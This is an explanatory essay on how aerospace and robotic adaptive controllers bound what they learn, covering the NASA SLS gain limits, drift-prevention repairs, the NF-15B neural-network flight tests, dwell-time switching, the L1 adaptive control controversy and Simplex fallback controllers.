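NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions, has an adaptive controller with an explicit budget for how much stability margin adaptation may use. The rocket bends in flight and its propellant sloshes. *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control* reports that a conventional controller, with gains engineers chose in advance for each stage of the ascent, met all the stability criteria but "with little excess margin".

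Other rockets had failed because of errors in their models. In *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023) mention a Conestoga rocket lost in 1995. Its designers had the wrong frequency for one of its bending vibrations, so the controller reinforced the vibration, and the constant steering used up the hydraulic fluid. VanZwieten and colleagues argue that a feature like the SLS's might have prevented the loss.

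The adaptive part multiplies the conventional controller's output by a gain k, which is normally 1. Ignoring the limits and simplifying a filter, VanZwieten and colleagues write the flown rule as

(1/c) × rate of change of k = Ke × ye − Ks × ys − (k − 1).

The first term on the right is the up-gain. A simple onboard simulation predicts how the rocket should move, and ye grows when the real motion differs from the prediction, for example because the rocket responds sluggishly. The second term is the spectral damper, which measures how strongly the engine-steering commands oscillate at frequencies typical of bending and slosh. Its designers took the idea from the adaptive controllers of the early 1960s, including the X-15's. The last term is leakage, which returns k to 1 when the other two are near zero. The constants Ke and Ks set the strength of the first two terms, and c sets how fast k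 changes. If a tracking error contributes a steady 0.4 and the damper contributes nothing, k moves towards 1.4, and it returns to 1 when the error disappears.

*Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes versions in which k must stay between 0.5 and 2.0, or about 6 dB either way. This range matches NASA's guideline for conventional launch-vehicle controllers, under which they should have a gain margin of at least 6 dB in both directions to cover errors in the model. A rocket with only this minimum margin and an accurate model would be near the edge of instability if k became stuck at one of its limits. Letting k vary this much makes sense only if it usually moves in the direction that helps, or if the rocket has more than the minimum margin.

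The classical margin also assumes a constant gain. A gain that changes in step with the oscillation can make the system unstable even if every value it takes would be stable when held fixed. For example, suppose a weight hangs on a spring with almost no friction, and the controller's gain sets the spring's stiffness. At any fixed stiffness, the oscillation slowly dies away. But if the stiffness is 0.5 whenever the weight moves away from the centre and 2 whenever it moves back, its speed at the centre nearly doubles with each half-swing.

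To check for this, VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall applied the circle criterion, a test that covers every pattern of variation within a range. The engineer plots the number PC for every frequency. A fixed gain k brings the loop to the edge of instability if the curve passes through −1/k. For a gain that may vary freely between 0.5 and 2, the curve must stay outside a disc whose diameter runs from −2 to −0.5. If it does, and the loop is stable at k = 1, no variation within the range can destabilise the loop.

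The analysts used this test to judge how much margin to allocate to adaptation, and recommended narrower limits if a later check found that the range exceeded the available margin. The test is pessimistic in one respect, because it is based on the worst pattern of variation instead of the one the rule would produce. It also assumes that the gain has no memory, which isn't true of the real rule. On a simplified rocket model, a second numerical method mostly agreed with the test, but late in the flight the second method gave a larger margin than the classical one for a fixed gain. This is impossible, because a fixed gain is one of the patterns that both methods must cover. The analysts attributed the result to numerical problems.

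The engineers then estimated how much margin adaptation adds. In a detailed simulation, they changed the fixed gain or added delay until the rocket became unstable, with adaptation on and off. Adaptation added 5 dB of gain margin on average, so the rocket tolerated a gain error about 1.8 times as large. The theoretical maximum was about 6 dB. The benefit fell to as little as 2.8 dB during deliberate test movements, when the engineers made the adaptation rule less sensitive. Adaptation also reduced the phase margin by about 5 degrees, against a guideline of 30 degrees, but only with severe delays. These figures are somewhat less strict than classical margins because a simulated rocket can survive a brief period of instability.

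In ordinary simulations the adaptive part did very little, as intended, even when the analysts varied about 450 properties of the rocket and its surroundings. These runs hardly tested the rule, so the team built 48 stress cases with more extreme faults. In one, the conventional controller became too weak to hold the rocket against aerodynamic forces. The adaptive gain rose and kept the rocket in a small, steady oscillation. In another, the controller excited a bending vibration. The steering actuators worked until they failed when there was no adaptation, but with adaptation the gain fell and they survived, although they exceeded their specified workload near the end of the burn. In both cases adaptation prevented a disaster but did not restore normal performance. The analysts acknowledge that there could be failures nobody has thought of.

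The formal stability proof covers less than these simulations. It is a Lyapunov proof, which shows that a quantity similar to energy must decrease. It applies to the up-gain and the leakage but not to the spectral damper, which protects against bending and slosh. The analysts also had to alter the rule to make a proof possible, for instance by driving the gain with the same error signal that the gain multiplies. With leakage included, the proof shows only that errors become small, not that they vanish. It also does not account for the limits on k and on the engines' movement, so a gain that satisfies the proof may be larger than the rocket can use.

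VanZwieten and colleagues report that the programme later incorporated the recommended changes. For the spectral damper, the engineers used describing functions, the technique that predicted the X-15's limit cycle. This helped them choose the rule's settings and remove some unintended behaviour that had appeared in simulation.

Before the SLS rocket flew, NASA tested its control software on an F/A-18 fighter jet, using another program to make the jet respond as slowly as the rocket. *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Hanson, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes about 100 rocket-like trajectories. When two engines were stuck at full deflection and the wind changed suddenly, adaptation prevented a simulated loss of the vehicle. When there was an unstable vibration, adaptation recovered the rocket in simulation but only delayed its loss in the flight test, where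 the vibration turned out to be stronger.

In some flights, a pilot also steered by hand. When one pilot moved the stick briskly, the spectral damper responded to the movements as if they were vibration and lowered the gain. The jet became sluggish, so the pilot pushed harder, which lowered the gain again. The pilot and the damper were both adapting, and each made the other's task harder. Adaptation increased the pilots' workload in three of four fault-free attempts, but it helped when the fixed gain was too high. The manual mode was only a prototype, and Hanson and colleagues suggested filtering the pilot's commands.

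The SLS first flew on November 16, 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. According to VanZwieten and colleagues, k stayed within 10% of 1 for most of the ascent. The exception was the gain for left–right turning between 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the two boosters burned out slightly unevenly. The engineers had expected this, and the gain stayed within the range of their simulations. The rolling motion was more active than in the standard simulations, probably because of friction in the engine bearings. The flight was good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm on a healthy rocket, but it couldn't test the larger corrections because no problem was serious enough to require them.

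The second flight, Artemis II, launched with four astronauts on April 1, 2026. NASA (2026) reported in an early assessment that the rocket placed the spacecraft accurately, and that the spacecraft was traveling at more than 18,000 miles per hour when the main engines shut down. The assessment contains no measurements of the adaptive gain, so we can't tell from it how much of the budget the controller used.

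## How can a controller's learned adjustments be kept within bounds?

The Space Launch System's designers had only a few gains to bound, and they knew each should normally be 1. Most adaptive controllers have many parameters whose proper values nobody knows in advance. Engineers have developed several standard modifications to the adaptation rule to keep such parameters from drifting.

### Five repairs and their prices

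Take the basic rule for a single parameter θ,

rate of change of θ = γ × φ × e,

where γ is the adaptation gain, φ is the signal that θ multiplies, and e is the error. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ and φ both be 1. Suppose a constant disturbance causes an error of 0.02 that no value of θ can remove. The rule then raises θ by 0.02 every second, and after 1,000 seconds θ is 20.

A good repair should stop this drift without preventing useful learning. In a second test, there is no disturbance and the correct value of θ for the plant is 2, so the error is 2 − θ. With θ starting at zero, the repairs give these results.

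| Repair | Rate of change of θ | With the disturbance | When the plant needs θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | γφe | 20 after 1,000 seconds and still rising | reaches 2 |
| normalisation | γφe / (1 + φ²) | 10 after 1,000 seconds and still rising | reaches 2 at half the speed |
| leakage (σ-modification), σ = 0.1 | γφe − σθ | settles at 0.2 | settles at 1.82 |
| error-scaled leakage (e-modification), σ = 0.1 | γφe − σ × (size of e) × θ | creeps towards 10 | reaches 2 |
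| dead zone of 0.05 | γφe if e is larger than 0.05, otherwise 0 | doesn't move | stops at 1.95 |
| projection with a limit of 3 | γφe, or 0 if θ would pass 3 | stops at 3 | reaches 2 |

Normalisation counters the MIT rule's problem with large signals. If φ is 10 and the error is 10 × (2 − θ), the basic rule moves θ towards 2 at a rate per second of 100 times the remaining distance, while the normalised rule moves it at just under 1 times that distance. Such a bound is useful in stability proofs because, as Landau and colleagues point out, the designer can't assume that the plant's signals stay bounded. The controller has to keep them bounded. Normalisation slows drift but doesn't stop it, and it also slows learning when signals are large.

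Leakage stops drift. At a leakage rate of 0.1 per second, θ settles at 0.2, where the pull of 0.1 × 0.2 cancels the push of 0.02. The designer doesn't need to know the right value of θ or the size of the disturbance. However, the pull continues when there is no disturbance, so in the second test an error of 0.18 remains to balance it. If the plant needed θ = 4, the remaining error would be 0.36. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) identifies this offset as the method's main disadvantage, because it depends on the unknown parameter and the designer therefore can't control it. Reducing the leakage rate to 0.01 per second cuts the error in the second test to 0.02, but it also lets the disturbance push θ to 2.

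Error-scaled leakage avoids the offset because its pull falls to zero with the error. *Scalability Concept for Predictable Closed-Loop Response of Adaptive Controllers* (2014) describes it as ordinary leakage with a damping coefficient that varies with the size of the error. However, the pull is weak when errors are small but persistent. In the drift test, θ drifts toward 10, fifty times further than with ordinary leakage.

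With a dead zone, the controller does not adjust θ when the error is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the designer must know how large an error the disturbances can cause. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.05, θ would drift as fast as it would without a dead zone. If the threshold is too large, the controller leaves errors uncorrected that it could have reduced.

Projection is a scope limit. With several parameters, it removes only the part of an update that points out of the permitted region. Suppose two parameters must stay within a distance of 5 from zero and have reached (3, 4), on the boundary. The rule would move them in the direction (1, 1). Projection subtracts the outward part, (0.84, 1.12), and leaves (0.16, −0.12), which runs along the boundary. In practice, designers make the removal gradual. The version in *L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems* (2021) starts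 to remove the outward part in a thin layer inside the boundary and removes all of it at the boundary.

Projection does no harm if the right parameter values lie inside the allowed region, since it then blocks only movements away from them. The stability argument depends on this condition. In *Handling actuator magnitude and rate saturation in uncertain over-actuated systems* (2020), for example, the key inequality is based on the assumption that the true parameters lie within the limits. If the correct value of θ is 4 and the limit is 3, an error of 1 remains permanently. Choosing the limit can be difficult. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in experiments, but that there is no well-defined procedure for setting the limit. One suggestion is to run several experiments without projection and see how far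 the parameters move.

Most of these repairs guarantee that the error will eventually enter a certain band and stay there, but not that it will reach zero. A disturbance can cause an error of 0.02, and so can a parameter that is 0.02 too low. The update rule uses only the error, so it cannot distinguish the two causes. If it responds to such errors, disturbances can move the parameters, but if it ignores them, small parameter mistakes remain.

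As in bursting, the drift can go unnoticed while control is good. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) simulates a controller without leakage that performed very well under a persistent disturbance while its four parameters grew without bound.

*Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) demonstrates the later stages of this process on a real structure. The researchers clamped a half-metre aluminium beam in a vise, shook it 20 times a second, and let an adaptive controller drive a second shaker to cancel the vibration. This worked at first, but the controller's parameters kept changing and the vibration eventually got worse again. An ordinary dead zone works poorly here because an oscillating error passes through zero twice in every cycle, even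 when the vibration is large. Paredes Salazar and Goel instead averaged the vibration's energy over a short period and froze the parameters whenever the average was low enough. This kept the vibration low, although they have not yet proved that the parameters must stay bounded.

### A fighter jet that learned in flight

In 2006, NASA tested several of these repairs together on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. Its Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable without any information about what had broken. A conventional controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate how the control surfaces should move. Three neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections and kept learning during the flight. The networks were of the simplest kind and had 23 weights in total.

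According to Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, the weights changed 80 times a second by the rule

rate of change of W = −G × (U × B + L × (size of U) × W),

where W is a weight, B its input, U the error signal and G the adaptation gain. The term with L is error-scaled leakage. The engineers also limited the weights and added dead zones. To set the dead zones, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failures, and made each zone 20% larger than the errors they observed.

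*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes an aircraft controller with a mathematical proof that its errors and weights would stay bounded. The proof didn't cover faults in the hardware running the networks, a single research computer with no backup. The engineers therefore put the safety monitors and the limits on the networks' commands in the flight-critical processors, which had backups. If the research computer failed, these processors could disconnect it and return the aircraft to conventional control.

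The pilot chose the test conditions on a cockpit display. A function called Pick-a-Limit selected one of two sets of flight limits. The stricter set capped the roll rate at 75 degrees per second, for example, and the other at 300. If the aircraft exceeded any limit, the networks disengaged. Dial-a-Gain selected a simulated failure, and Choose-a-Test selected a network with its own file of gains, dead zones and weight limits. Engaging everything took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room had to clear each one.

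The engineers worried most about a hardover, in which a faulty network suddenly commands a large movement and holds it. In a simulated pitch-up hardover, Pick-a-Limit disengaged the network at 6 g, which was too late to keep momentum from carrying the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, it never reacted because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

A floating limiter keeps the network's command within a window that moves slowly to follow it. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed. If the command reaches the edge, the limiter holds it there, stops the network's learning and starts a timer. If the command stays at the edge too long, the network disengages.

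For pitch, with one tail surface locked at its normal position, the window extended 52 units either side of the command and could move by 90 units a second. (A unit is an angular acceleration of one degree per second squared.) The timer allowed a tenth of a second before the network was disengaged. If a faulty network suddenly output 300 units, the aircraft would receive 52 at first and 61 by the time the network disengaged. In the simulated pitch hardover, the floating limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

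A rate limit can't catch a command that grows slowly, so Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004) combined one with a fixed outer range in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*. Their original design monitored nine categories of abnormal situation, including those in the networks' weights and the movements of individual control surfaces. They reduced it to six signals to make it easier to validate, which made it somewhat slower to detect problems.

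The window was very tight before a simulated failure, when the networks had little to do, and looser afterwards so that they could respond. In flight, it caused no needless disengagements during normal piloting, but it disengaged the system a few times when the pilots flew aggressively.

### Did learning make the aircraft easier to fly?

The engineers simulated two kinds of failure. In the first, they changed how the aircraft's canards responded. These small wings near the nose moved automatically to keep the aircraft stable, and the change made it less stable in pitch. In the second, the left half of the horizontal tail stayed locked at its normal position, or at 2 or 4 degrees from it. Pulling back on the stick then produced more roll than pitch.

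Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold their position. On the Cooper–Harper scale, 1 is best and 10 is worst, and ratings up to 3 count as satisfactory. A second scale measures pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and reinforce it; 1 means no such tendency. The table gives the handling rating followed by the oscillation rating, as reported by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

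| Simulated failure | Pilot | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canards | A | 3, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Canards | B | 4, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Tail locked at normal position | A | 5, 4 on the first flight; 3, 3 on a later one | 3, 4 improving to 3 |
| Tail locked at normal position | B | 4, 4 | pitch 4, 2; roll 7, 4 |
| Tail locked 2 degrees off | A | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Tail locked 2 degrees off | B | 3, 2 | pitch 4, 2; roll 7, 5 |
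| Tail locked 4 degrees off | A | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Tail locked 4 degrees off | B | 3, 2 | pitch 4, 2; roll 4, 2 |

Learning helped both pilots with the canard failure in this task. With the locked tail, it helped Pilot A slightly in one case but gave Pilot B a serious problem in roll in two cases. The samples are small, and the pilots were also adapting. Pilot A's rating of the same failure without learning improved from 5 to 3 between flights, as large a gain as any from the networks. Bomben and colleagues suggested using guest pilots who hadn't already practised on milder failures.

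The results were again mixed when the pilots tracked a target through a 3 g turn. With the tail locked at its normal position, learning improved Pilot A's rating for getting onto the target from 5 to 3, but worsened Pilot B's rating for oscillation in pitch from 2 to 5. Bomben and colleagues concluded that, with this kind of failure, learning made the aircraft much more prone to oscillation in pitch. They also reported that the system had needed extensive tuning, which undermines the case that it could cope with unforeseen failures.

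Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll problem in formation flight to a single weight that fed roll commands into the pitch network. The weight reduced unwanted pitching but made the roll response unusual. In their model, a larger weight in the roll network corrected this with no apparent drawback. The roll network never learned that larger weight because the errors, even during the oscillation, stayed inside the dead zone that protected the weights from drift.

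One pitch weight usually reached its limit during the formation task, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes thought a higher limit might have allowed better control.

Later flights tested more severe canard failures. Bosworth estimated the stability margins from flight data in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. In the most severe case flown with learning, the pitch loop could tolerate a fall in gain of only 18% and had a phase margin of 17 degrees with learning off, compared with 44% and 46 degrees with learning on.

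However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, which raised the gain further. The aircraft followed its ideal response more closely, but its margin against further increases in gain shrank. A still higher gain could eventually have made the airframe vibrate. The learning rule did not measure the stability margin, so it would respond only once oscillations began. Bosworth recommended feeding such a measurement into the adaptation.

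### Limits on weights and limits on commands

A weight limit doesn't by itself bound the command that a network produces. If a weight can't exceed 0.5, an input of 10 produces a command of at most 5, but an input of 100 can produce 50. A separate output limit of 20 would cap the larger command regardless of the weight. If the output limit runs on another processor, it still works when the learning computer has failed. The F-15's weight limits couldn't protect against such a failure because they were settings in the research computer's files.

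An output limit, however, does not stop the weights from growing. While the limiter holds a command at 20, the error may persist and the learning rule may keep raising the weight. If the weight reaches 10, an error of only 2 produces the full command of 20 and an error of −2 produces the full command in the opposite direction, so the controller acts almost like a switch. This is a good reason to stop learning while a command is at its limit, as the floating limiter did.

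Even together, the two kinds of limit didn't prevent Pilot B's oscillations. The floating limiter let commands swing back and forth at full speed inside its window because it was designed to stop sustained movements in one direction. The weight limits kept each weight within its own range but still allowed combinations that made the aircraft hard to fly.

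## How should slow learning be separated from fast control?

Limits on weights and commands do not determine how fast a system should learn. The right speed depends on how quickly the feedback loop settles and how quickly the world changes. The controller should normally learn more slowly than the loop settles, so that the effect of one adjustment is visible before the next. It should also learn faster than the world changes, so that what it has learned is still true.

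Suppose the heater's controller has to learn how much power makes up for the heat leaking through the walls. Each minute it takes a noisy measurement m and updates its estimate p:

p(next) = p + γ × (m − p).

As the weather cools, the true value rises by 0.001 kilowatts a minute, and a typical measurement is off by 0.1 kilowatts. The estimate lags behind the true value by 0.001/γ.

| Learning rate γ | Lag behind the weather | Typical error from noise | Typical total error |
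|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 kW | 0.007 kW | 0.10 kW |
| 0.1 | 0.01 kW | 0.023 kW | 0.025 kW |
| 1 | 0.001 kW | 0.1 kW | 0.10 kW |

At a rate of 0.1, the estimate depends mainly on about the last ten minutes. That is longer than the few minutes the heating loop takes to settle, and shorter than the 100 minutes the weather takes to shift the true value by one typical measurement error.

### Stability at every setting isn't enough

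The weight on a spring of varying stiffness was stable at every fixed setting, but not while the setting changed. A textbook example by Markus and Yamabe shows how much the speed of the change matters. The state is a point (x, y) that should return to zero, and it moves according to

x′ = 0.5x + y, y′ = −x − y.

The system's eigenvalues, which give its rates of growth and rotation, are −0.25 ± 0.66i. The point therefore spirals inwards, and its distance from zero shrinks roughly as e^(−0.25t).

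If the whole pattern of motion now rotates clockwise about zero at 1 radian per second, one solution grows as e^(0.5t), reaching 148 times its original size after ten seconds. Yet the eigenvalues at every instant are the same as before, and the point would spiral inwards if the rotation stopped.

Josić and Rosenbaum explain this geometrically in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*. A point on the x-axis moves outwards at a rate of 0.5 while turning clockwise at 1 radian per second. In the frozen system, this turning carries the point into a region where it moves inwards. If the pattern of motion turns with the point at the same speed, the point stays in the direction of growth.

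A theorem by Josić and Rosenbaum implies that this system is unstable only at clockwise speeds between 0.29 and 1.71 radians per second. Below 0.29, a full turn takes more than 21 seconds, which is long enough for the point to spiral inwards. Above 1.71, the point passes through the directions of growth and shrinkage so quickly that their effects average out.

The frozen test can also classify a stable system as unstable. In an example by Wu, which Josić and Rosenbaum also describe, every frozen system is unstable but the rotating one is stable. Checking each setting is therefore useful only together with a rate limit. If all the frozen systems are stable by a common margin and the settings change slowly enough, the whole system is stable.

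### Averaging

When a parameter changes slowly, engineers can analyse it by averaging. They treat the parameter as constant while the fast signals go through their cycles, calculate the average rate at which those signals would change it, and then model it as changing at that rate.

Let θ be the error in one parameter, φ the signal that θ multiplies, and ε a small adaptation gain. The product φθ passes through the lags of the plant, written H, before it appears as an error that the adaptation rule can use. If φ is a sum of waves with amplitudes A at frequencies ω, averaging gives

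rate of change of θ = −(ε/2) × [sum of A² × Re H(jω)] × θ.

Re H(jω), the real part of H, is the plant's amplification at that frequency times the cosine of its lag. It is positive if the lag is less than a quarter of a cycle and negative if the lag is between a quarter and three-quarters of a cycle. A wave for which it is negative moves θ the wrong way on average, because its effect arrives too late. The parameter error decays if the sum is positive and grows if it is negative. This is the Riedle–Kokotović criterion. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) gives a short proof that also covers several parameters.

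With the extra lag of a tenth of a second, Anderson's plant is H(s) = 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)). Re H is 0.446 at 1 radian per second and −0.0446 at 10. A slow wave of amplitude 1 outweighs a fast wave of amplitude 3, since 9 × 0.0446 is less than 0.446, but it can't outweigh one of amplitude 4. With the larger fast wave, θ doubles about every 9 minutes at ε = 0.01 and about every 86 minutes at ε = 0.001. Slower learning delays the drift but doesn't reverse it. Kokotovic and colleagues note that such drift can occur at infinitesimally low gains, even with signals that meet the formal requirement for excitation.

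They suggest filtering the signals to weaken the harmful frequencies. For the plant above, the filter 1/(s + 1) raises the largest tolerable fast wave from 3.2 to 22 times the slow one. The criterion also quantifies Åström's advice about the command's frequency.

The proof treats φ as unaffected by the parameters, which is true only close to the desired behaviour. It also assumes that the loop is stable when the parameters are held fixed, so it covers slow adaptation that improves a stable loop but not adaptation that has to stabilise an unstable one. *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters* (2025) includes a simulation of a drone that needed adaptation to stabilise it. The controller chosen at the start couldn't do so, but one that kept updating its estimates could. Very slow learning wouldn't help in that case, because the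 drone would be lost before the estimates improved enough.

### Two learners at different speeds

Sometimes one learner depends on another. In actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how well the actor's current behaviour works. The actor uses these estimates to improve, but every change to the actor makes them slightly out of date.

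Suppose the actor has a single setting y, for which the correct critic value is 2y. The critic's present value x moves towards it, while the actor moves at a speed ε:

x′ = 2y − x, y′ = ε × (y − x).

If the critic has settled, x equals 2y and the actor moves steadily to its goal at zero. The pair is stable for any ε below 1. When ε is above 1, the actor moves before the critic has caught up, and the oscillations grow.

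Vivek Borkar proved a general result of this kind in 1997 for learners with noisy data. At step n, the fast learner uses a step size a(n) and the slow one b(n). The step sizes must satisfy three conditions:

- The sums of a(n) and of b(n) are infinite, so neither learner can stop short of its goal because its steps have run out.
- The sums of a(n)² and of b(n)² are finite, so the accumulated effect of noise dies away.
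- The ratio b(n)/a(n) goes to zero, so the slow learner eventually looks frozen to the fast one.

Step sizes of 1/n^0.6 for the fast learner and 1/n for the slow one satisfy all three. After a thousand steps, the slow learner's step is 6% of the fast one's, and after a million it is 0.4%. If the fast learner would converge for every fixed setting of the slow one, and both stay bounded, then the slow learner behaves as if the fast one had already converged at every step. The slow learner's convergence can then be studied separately.

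With shrinking step sizes, both learners eventually almost stop, so, as in recursive least squares, they adapt too slowly to follow a changing world. Constant step sizes keep them responsive, but then they only hover near the solution. With large neural networks, you also usually can't check that the critic would converge for every fixed actor.

### How often may a system switch controllers?

Some systems switch from one controller to another instead of adjusting one gradually, so there is no small step to limit. A rate limit can instead set a minimum average time between switches, called the average dwell time.

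For each controller, choose an energy-like quantity V, as in a Lyapunov proof, that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Suppose V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt) while that controller is running. The controllers have different V's, so the value can jump when one replaces another. Let μ be the largest factor by which it can rise. After N switches in a time T,

V(T) ≤ μ^N × e^(−λT) × V(0).

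If the switches are τ seconds apart on average, N is T/τ, and the bound becomes

V(T) ≤ e^((ln μ/τ − λ)T) × V(0).

This shrinks to zero if τ is greater than ln μ / λ.

One test case switches the Markus–Yamabe system between two frozen positions a quarter-turn apart. Suitable choices are V = x² + 1.5xy + y² for one position and V = x² − 1.5xy + y² for the other, and both shrink as e^(−0.5t). Their ratio is largest at points such as (1, −1), where the first is 0.5 and the second is 3.5, so μ is 7. The average dwell time must exceed ln 7 / 0.5, or 3.9 seconds.

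Switching every 2.4 seconds makes the state grow by about 45% per switch, even though both systems are stable. Switching regularly every 3.5 seconds is safe here but fails the test, because the test must also cover irregular patterns. Engineers usually also allow a few extra switches in a burst. The state still returns to zero in the long run, but in this example three extra switches could temporarily multiply V by 343 and the distance from zero by about 18.

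### L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control lets the learner run faster than the control loop and slows down the control signal that reaches the plant, whereas the methods so far slow down the learner itself. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) describes the aim as making adaptive flight controllers cheaper to certify. Engineers had needed many simulations to find a good adaptation gain for each flight condition.

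In the simplest case, the plant is

x′ = −ax + u + θx,

where u is the command and θ is unknown. The controller simulates a copy of the plant that uses an estimate of θ, and it corrects the estimate whenever the copy and the plant disagree. An ordinary adaptive controller would immediately use the estimate to cancel the term θx. An L1 controller first passes the command through a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. With a cut-off at 10 radians per second, for example, a simple filter passes 99.5% of a wave at 1 radian per second but only 10% of a wave at 100.

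Hovakimyan and colleagues prove that the difference between the copy and the plant never exceeds 2θmax/√Γ, where Γ is the adaptation gain and θmax is the largest possible size of θ. If θmax is 5, a gain of 10,000 keeps the difference to at most 0.1. They acknowledge that this bound alone doesn't prove stability, because the plant and the copy could both grow without bound while staying close to each other, which the filter has to prevent. They argue that robustness then depends on the filter, so only the speed of the computer limits how fast the estimator may run. The *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* on Naira Hovakimyan's website states that adaptation can be arbitrarily fast while the delay margin stays above a fixed positive value.

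The developers also tested an L1 controller on the Rohrs counterexample, the best-known failure in the field. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2011) reports the flight tests. Its co-authors include Lena Valavani, who also co-wrote the paper that introduced the counterexample.

### Is L1 control adaptive?

In 2014 several prominent researchers in adaptive control attacked these claims. Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argued that the filter makes the learning irrelevant. Their proof is short enough to follow for the plant above when the target is zero. Write θ̂ for the estimate and k for the filter's cut-off. The filtered command obeys

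u′ = −k × (u + θ̂x).

The plant's equation says that u + θx equals x′ + ax. Substituting this gives

u′ = −k × (x′ + ax) − k × (θ̂ − θ) × x.

Without the last term, this is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the most common kind in industry, which responds to the present error and to its accumulated total. Its two gains, k and ka, don't depend on θ, so an engineer could build it without any learning component. The last term contains all the effects of learning, and Ortega and Panteley prove that it fades to zero if the signals stay bounded. They also prove that if the fixed PI controller doesn't stabilise the plant, the L1 controller doesn't either.

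Their result restricts the choice of filter too. If a is 1 and θ is 3, the plant's state grows at a rate of 2 per second without control, and the PI controller is stable only if k is above 2. A slower filter would hold back corrections the plant needs. A very high k removes the filtering and leaves an ordinary adaptive controller.

In *L1-Adaptive Control* (2014), Ioannou, Annaswamy, Narendra and others found that adding the filter to an adaptive controller for a simple plant worsened the bounds on performance and stability margin. They also warned that very high adaptation gains make the equations hard to solve numerically and the controller less robust to unmodelled dynamics.

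Hovakimyan's group rejected the theoretical claims and published a point-by-point rebuttal. Other engineers defended the method in *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018). They agree that high gains can cause numerical difficulties but argue that these can be remedied, and they deny that the filter reduces robustness to unmodelled dynamics. In their view, an ordinary adaptive controller at high gain sends fast oscillations straight to the plant, and the filter prevents this. L1 theory also limits how far the commands can deviate from their ideal values during the transition, while the standard scheme guarantees no such limit.

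Part of the disagreement seems to be about what to compare. If adaptation is slow enough to be safe without a filter, the lag that a filter adds can only be a drawback. If adaptation is very fast, removing the filter could be much worse than the lag. There is less to dispute about the long-run behaviour. Ortega and Panteley quote a 2011 paper in which L1's own developers write that the controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". However, the proof applies to linear plants with constant unknown parameters, and engineers often use L1 methods against disturbances that keep changing, such as gusts of wind.

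Recent drone controllers apply the filter in different places. The controller in *Online Adaptation for Flying Quadrotors in Tight Formations* (2025) estimates the unexplained acceleration, filters the estimate, and puts it into the model it uses for planning. The controller in *L1-MPPI* (2026) adds a filtered correction directly to the planner's commands. A filter of this kind with a cut-off of 10 radians per second, updated 100 times a second, would pass on less than 10% of a sudden error in the first update.

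*Actuator-Lag-Aligned Composite Learning for Adaptive Quadrotor Control Under a Rotor-Command Activity Budget* (2026) shows that filtering doesn't guarantee steady control. The goal was to let a drone adapt while its rotor commands fluctuated at most 5% more in hover than under a fixed controller. Filtering the measurements used for adaptation reduced the median excess from 14% to 4%, but no filter setting kept every run within the 5% limit, and software timeouts affected 23 of the 40 hover runs. On a more demanding path, the adaptive controller cut the average tracking error from 619 to 483 millimetres, but its rotor commands fluctuated more than the fixed controller's, by 33% without the filter and 54% with it.

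### A verified controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs the learned controller with a simple one that engineers have verified to be safe. A monitor checks the state many times a second and hands control to the simple controller just before recovery would become impossible. The architecture doesn't limit the learned controller's speed.

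Suppose a learned controller drives a cart towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and a simple controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 1 metre. But the monitor checks only every tenth of a second, and before the next check the learned controller might accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. The cart would then cover another 0.21 metres, reach 2.2 metres per second, and need 1.21 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller when the wall is 1.42 metres away. If it checked only once a second, it would have to switch at 7 metres, so more frequent checks let the learned controller operate closer to the wall.

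This argument holds whatever the learned controller contains and however often it changes, but it depends on how well the cart can brake. If the floor is wet and the cart can slow down at only 1 metre per second squared, the safe distance is 2.63 metres, and a takeover at 1.42 metres comes too late. The verified controller has to be good enough for every condition the plant might reach, including those that adaptation was meant to handle. Repeated takeovers also count as switches, so the dwell-time problem can return.

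### Learning that can't move the safety constraints

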